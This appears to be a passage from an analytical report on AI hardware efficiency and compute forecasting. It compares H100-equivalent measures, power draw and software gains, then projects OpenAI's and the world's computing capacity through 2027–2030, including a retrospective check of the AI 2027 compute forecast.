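An H100 rated at 700 W would therefore draw 525–700 W in prefill, 350–420 W in decode and 140 W when idle. Power falls much less between prefill and decode than the rate of arithmetic does. In the Kimi example, the arithmetic units were busy only about 5% of the time in decode, so each operation used far more energy than in prefill.

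Results per megawatt depend on whether the tester used rated or measured power. If a chip draws 55% of its rated power, its output per measured watt is 1.8 times its output per rated watt. Measured power is better for estimating electricity use, while rated power is safer for deciding how many chips a site can power, unless the operator can reliably cap their draw.

These measurements are a rough guide to current fleets. They cover one small model and no Blackwell chips, and the H100 readings leave out the rest of the server. A large system serving many users at once would probably keep its chips busier.

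### Separating hardware from software

Better software can raise output on the same chips as much as a new chip generation does. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens a second on the model Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after three changes to an open-source serving program. The gain was 19-fold mostly because the earlier software suited the chip poorly.

Software can also improve the performance of mature chips. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reports a fourfold rise in the GB200's performance per watt from software alone. doubleAI, in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), claims three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same B200s. It also says its result, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, beats every comparable published GB300 result. If so, the software gain was larger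 than the hardware difference between the two systems. Golden and colleagues, who had no commercial interest in the software, found a smaller effect. Turning off the H100's main optimizations increased the time per token by up to 2.14 times.

Some gains come from equipment around the chips. Nexithon describes an eight-hour test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300s with 512 active sessions. Adding shared storage for users' caches raised output 3.7-fold, because the GPUs no longer had to reprocess the same text. This improvement would change neither the chips' H100e nor their rated power.

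Support for a number format comes partly from hardware and partly from software. An H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, but it can store weights in 4-bit and convert them before calculating, which halves the weight data it has to read compared with 8-bit. In the InferenceX comparison, switching the GB300 from 8-bit to 4-bit raised its maximum advantage from 65 times to 100 times, a factor of about 1.5, while its rated speed rose by a factor of 3.

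The cleanest way to measure the hardware gain alone is to test old and new chips at the same time, each with its best software, on the same model and at the same response speed. To measure the software gain, testers can run old and new software on one chip. Even then, the size of each gain may depend on the other. Suppose an H100 produces 100 tokens a second with old software and 200 with new software, while a GB300 produces 1,000 and 3,000. Output grows 30-fold from the H100 with old software to the GB300 with new software. The hardware gain is 10-fold with old software but 15-fold with new software, because the new software helps the GB300 more.

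Prices depend on even more factors. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. The yearly fall in price therefore doesn't measure the gain in hardware efficiency alone.

### Choosing a measure

H100e is the best of these measures for training and for fleets whose use is unknown. It is also reasonable for inference with long new prompts and short answers, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Memory bandwidth is more informative for long answers, but only if the chips being compared use the same type of memory.

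The Inference Performance Index is suited to estimating how many agents a country's or company's chips could serve. Because its workload is fixed, it is useful for comparing years but less accurate for any particular service. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth varies substantially among agent workloads, so no single score can accurately represent all of them.

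A company choosing chips should test its own model at the response speed its users need. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends tokens per second per chip for comparing one model across platforms. Where power is scarce, the relevant figure is how many requests per megawatt finish within the speed targets.

A developer such as OpenAI, which divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, needs more than one measure. The fourfold growth in H100e describes the whole fleet's rated arithmetic. The index's 16-fold gain per megawatt is an estimate for agent inference only, so applying it to the whole fleet would assume the same improvement for training runs.

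## Forecasts from planned gigawatts

AI companies usually announce future data centers in gigawatts, often before anyone has chosen the chips, so forecasters have to assume a hardware efficiency to estimate computing capacity from these plans. Last year's efficiency gain is a poor guide because it reflects the chips a company happened to install that year. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing capacity to grow about fourfold again that year. Given the chips on sale, growth of 3.1- to 3.8-fold seems more likely, even if OpenAI gets all the power forecasters expect.

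### Counting only the chips added

The safer method leaves the existing fleet alone and applies an efficiency only to the new power:

future capacity = existing H100e + added MW × H100e per MW of the chips added − retired H100e

If a company replaces old chips on the same site, the power they free up counts as added MW. This makes little difference for OpenAI. Its A100s used roughly 100 MW at the end of 2023 and provided about 34,000 H100e. Using that power for GB300s instead would provide 114,000 H100e, a net gain of about 80,000, or less than 5% of the fleet's 1.74 million.

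The common shortcut of multiplying growth in power by last year's gain in fleet efficiency can overestimate computing growth when that gain came largely from a chip transition that can't be repeated. OpenAI's fleet efficiency rose 43% in 2025, mostly because it switched from Hopper to Blackwell. If its power tripled in 2026, to 5.7 GW, the shortcut would give 4.3-fold growth. But if OpenAI filled the new 3.8 GW with GB300s, it would gain 4.33 million H100e and end the year with 6.07 million, 3.5 times what it started with. Fleet efficiency would rise only 16%. However many GB300s OpenAI buys, its average can't exceed their 1,140 H100e per MW, which is 24% above the 916 it started from.

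### OpenAI at the end of 2026

Epoch AI based its expectation on third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Fourfold growth would take OpenAI from 1.74 million to 6.96 million H100e, an increase of 5.22 million. Dividing by the added power gives the efficiency that the new chips would need:

5 GW: 5,220,000 ÷ 3,100 MW = 1,684 H100e per MW

6 GW: 5,220,000 ÷ 4,100 MW = 1,273 H100e per MW

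Both are above the GB200's 1,210 H100e per MW, so OpenAI would need some Rubin chips, which provide about 2,460. If the rest were GB300s, Rubin chips would have to use 41% of the added power in the 5 GW case and 10% in the 6 GW case.

Rubin probably arrived too late to add much to either. Nvidia expected it to supply only a fifth of data center revenue from August to October 2026, and with a deployment lag of one quarter, chips sold after September wouldn't be running by the end of the year. It seems reasonable to give Rubin 5% of the added power, which makes the average for that power about 1,200 H100e per MW. OpenAI would then have 5.5 million H100e at 5 GW or 6.7 million at 6 GW, and these totals give the range of 3.1- to 3.8-fold growth.

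Planned spending supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour implied for the end of 2025, that would rent an average of 3.4 million H100e through the year. A fleet growing steadily from 1.74 million to 6.1 million, the middle of the range above, averages about 3.5 million. Fourfold growth would need an average of 3.8 million, which $50 billion would cover only if the price fell to about $1.51. But Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026. OpenAI's older contracts protect it from some of that increase, but its new capacity probably costs more.

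Whether "5–6 GW" refers to facility power or IT power affects the forecast more than the choice of chip does. If the third parties meant facility power, a PUE of 1.3 would leave 3.8–4.6 GW of IT power, and OpenAI's computing capacity would grow only 2.3- to 2.9-fold.

Forecasters disagree about how much power Anthropic will have. Kim reports that OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW by the end of 2026, well below the third-party figure. If the added power supports 1,200 H100e per MW, Anthropic's computing capacity would grow about 3.1-fold at 3.5 GW and 5.2-fold at 5.5 GW. OpenAI wrote the memo in April, before Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

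### OpenAI at the end of 2027

According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI also told its investors that it expected its own capacity to be in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027 and roughly 30 GW by 2030. Epoch AI used 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an illustration, which would mean that power grows 2.5-fold a year from 2025.

If OpenAI's computing capacity grew fourfold a year for two more years, it would reach 27.8 million H100e. The 10.1 GW added over those years would have to average about 2,580 H100e per MW. That is slightly more than Rubin provides, so OpenAI would fall just short even if it installed only Rubin from January 2026 onward.

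A more realistic forecast treats 2026 and 2027 separately. In the table, OpenAI is assumed to reach 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 with 6.06 million H100e. Rubin then fills 70% of the power added in 2027 and GB300s fill the rest, so the added power averages 2,064 H100e per MW. The 70% is only an assumption, but some of the added chips will probably be Blackwells because of the deployment lag.

| Power at end of 2027 | Efficiency of additions needed for fourfold growth (H100e per MW) | Forecast capacity (million H100e) | Forecast growth factor a year from 2025 |
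|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GW | 4,280 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 GW | 3,220 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| 12 GW | 2,580 | 19.5 | 3.3 |
| 14 GW | 2,160 | 23.6 | 3.7 |

The 8 GW row is there because OpenAI said in its memo that it had identified just over 8 GW of capacity. Kim's source said another 14 GW was in sight, but as part of the plan for 2030.

Several of OpenAI's largest announced projects won't add computing capacity by 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) describes a campus in Ohio with about 8 GW of IT capacity, which OpenAI plans to build in stages through 2032. It also describes 3.2 GW of contracted electricity in Georgia, with delivery between 2028 and 2032. The Georgia figure is electricity supply, not installed computing, and the utility can cut it by up to 1 GW when demand is high. The Ohio site may be the one in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt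 AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, since both deals date from August. If so, 10 GW would be the facility power and 8 GW the IT power, a plausible PUE of 1.25, and adding the two figures would count the same campus twice.

The 2027 target is in doubt. Radar Digital, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI executives discussed revising their 2027 capacity expectations after the US elections of November 2026, in which candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. They had not announced a decision. Two days after the discussions, OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company would go ahead with its US expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Both reports could be true, since OpenAI could keep building and still expect to finish later.

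Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reports that roughly half the US data centers due to open face delay or cancellation, partly because electrical components are scarce. A delay reduces computing capacity less in the long run than it does at first. If 1 GW slips from 2026 to 2027, OpenAI has about 1.2 million fewer H100e at the end of 2026. But if it then fills the site with Rubin chips, it gets 2.46 million H100e from the same power, provided nobody has already bought the older chips for the site.

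Nvidia chips also no longer make up almost all of OpenAI's additions. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a six-year contract for 457 MW of capacity with AMD's MI455X chips. That capacity would equal about 520,000 H100e at the GB300's efficiency, or 1.12 million at Rubin's. As OpenAI uses more suppliers, forecasters will need to estimate efficiency separately for each contract instead of relying on Nvidia's sales mix.

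OpenAI's plan implies much slower growth after 2027. Its power would grow from 12 GW to 30 GW in three years, or by a factor of 1.36 a year. With a 33% annual gain in fleet efficiency, computing capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Fourfold annual growth through 2030 would require 1.8 billion H100e. If OpenAI had 30 GW, it would need about 59,000 H100e per MW, which is 24 times Rubin's efficiency.

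### The AI 2027 forecast, 20 months later

An older forecast shows which of these assumptions tend to go wrong. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A supplement by Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean split this into better chips and more chips:

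1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23

The 1.35 is the yearly gain in operations per area of silicon, not per watt. The 1.65 is growth in the area of silicon that chip makers produce. Dean expected two manufacturing steps to limit that growth: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and production of high-bandwidth memory. Growth in power was calculated separately. The unit is the 8-bit H100e, which Epoch AI also uses, so the two sets of figures are comparable.

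| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 (million H100e) | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Added in 2025 (million H100e) | 11 | about 13 |
| World stock, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 18 | 20 |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Power of the stock, end of 2025 (GW) | 15 | 30 |

Dean's forecast growth rate was much too low, but the forecast level for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI now estimates. Some of the difference in 2024 comes from coverage, since Dean assumed about 2 million H100e from before 2023, while Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022.

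More silicon probably explains most of the faster growth. Dean expected the average chip made in 2025 to perform 1.22 times as many operations per area as an H100. A GB200 die is about 1.26 times as fast as an H100, so that assumption looks reasonable. Reaching 13 million H100e at that efficiency would take about 10.9 million H100-sized chips, up from Dean's 5.5 million for 2024. Production would have doubled instead of growing by a factor of 1.65.

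The forecast's largest error was in power. Dean allowed 1,000 W for each H100 in a data center and 1,700 W for each B200. Epoch AI's figures, which cover IT power but not cooling, are 1,454 W for the H100 and 2,090 W for the GB200. The chips running at the end of 2025 alone needed 22–27 GW, compared with the forecast 15 GW. The forecast did not reach 29 GW until the end of 2026, so someone tracking it by gigawatts would have concluded that the world was a year ahead of schedule, although computing capacity measured in H100e was about 10% ahead.

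Dean also expected Rubin to perform about 25% more 16-bit operations per watt than the B200. By Nvidia's final ratings, Rubin performs about 7% fewer 16-bit operations per watt than the GB200, but twice as many 8-bit operations per watt. An efficiency forecast for a chip two years away can therefore be too high or too low depending on the number format.

Spending has also exceeded Dean's forecast. Dean projected $600 billion of AI data center spending in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment of around $1 trillion worldwide in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in total since 2022. That leaves about $800 billion for the years up to 2025, close to the $780 billion that Dean gave for 2023 to 2025. The forecast was therefore about right through 2025, although "AI data center spending" and "AI investment" may not match exactly.

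Dean projected that the leading AI company's computing stock would grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold and the company's share of it growing 1.5-fold. OpenAI's stock grew faster in 2025, by a factor of about 4.5. For 2027, Dean projected that the leading company would have 15–20 million H100e and about 10 GW. The 12 GW case above gives 19.5 million H100e, so this part of the forecast will have been close if OpenAI meets its plan.

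Europe 2031's newer *Compute Forecast*, which follows unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, projects slower growth, with global capacity rising from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Growth falls from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031 in this forecast, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their output went to AI chips, they could supply 390–430 GW from 2026 onward.

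The slowdown so far may be smaller than those rates suggest. If annual growth falls steadily from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, 30 GW becomes roughly 370 GW in five years, so the later rates appear to describe power. The historical rate of 3.4 is much closer to Epoch AI's growth rate for computing capacity than to the growth in the world's power capacity, which was only about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2025. With fleet efficiency rising by a third each year, 2.2-fold growth in power would mean 2.9-fold growth in H100e, compared with the historical 3.4.

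Comparing countries by gigawatts can also misrepresent how much computing each has. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world capacity at 11.5% in GW but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips are less efficient. A gigawatt in China therefore provides about 43% as much computing as the world average.

### When developers run out of other people's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's stock, so their share of it has been rising. Epoch AI argues that this can't last. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and grow fourfold a year while the stock grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year:

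20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ = 84%

After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip makers add to the total. The starting point is realistic. By Epoch AI's September estimates, the two had 2.93 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 18% of the world's running chips if chips take one quarter to deploy, and 24% if they take two. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI brings the total to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%. If the computing capacity of all five grew a third faster than the world's, their share would reach 100% in about two to three and a half years.

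The timing is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would need nine years to go from 20% to 80% of the world's stock. If their computing grew fourfold but the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold, they would need three years.

Once they used nearly all of the industry's computing, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry did too. Computing per dollar improves by 30–49% a year, so spending would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 each year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, spending would reach $7–9 trillion in 2029 and $19–29 trillion in 2030. World output is a little over $100 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

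Epoch AI also cautions that slower growth in computing wouldn't stop progress, because companies can train new models with a fixed amount of computing, and their stock of it keeps growing even when spending is flat. For example, if companies triple their stock from 100 to 300 units in one year, then hold spending flat while price-performance improves 40% a year, they add 280, 392 and 549 units over the next three years. The stock therefore grows 1.9-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in those years.

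The percentages may also overstate how many of the remaining chips developers can get. Other customers hold much of the capacity under long contracts, and Google and Meta need many of their chips for advertising and recommendations. Developers can still buy access, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but at higher prices. Their growth could therefore slow well before their share gets near 100%.

OpenAI's plans suggest that its growth might slow before it runs out of chips to rent. Its planned 30 GW in 2030 would be about 8% of Europe 2031's 370 GW, compared with its 6% share of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025. On those figures, OpenAI's share of power barely rises, and its growth slows because of what it plans to build and can pay for. But those plans can change quickly. OpenAI's projected spending on computing through 2030 rose 43% between February and July 2026, according to *OpenAI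 said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), though the later figure may include more kinds of infrastructure. If $50 billion of the $856 billion falls in 2026, spending would have to grow about 64% a year to reach the total. At current gains in price-performance, that would buy 2.1 to 2.5 times as much computing each year, far short of fourfold growth.
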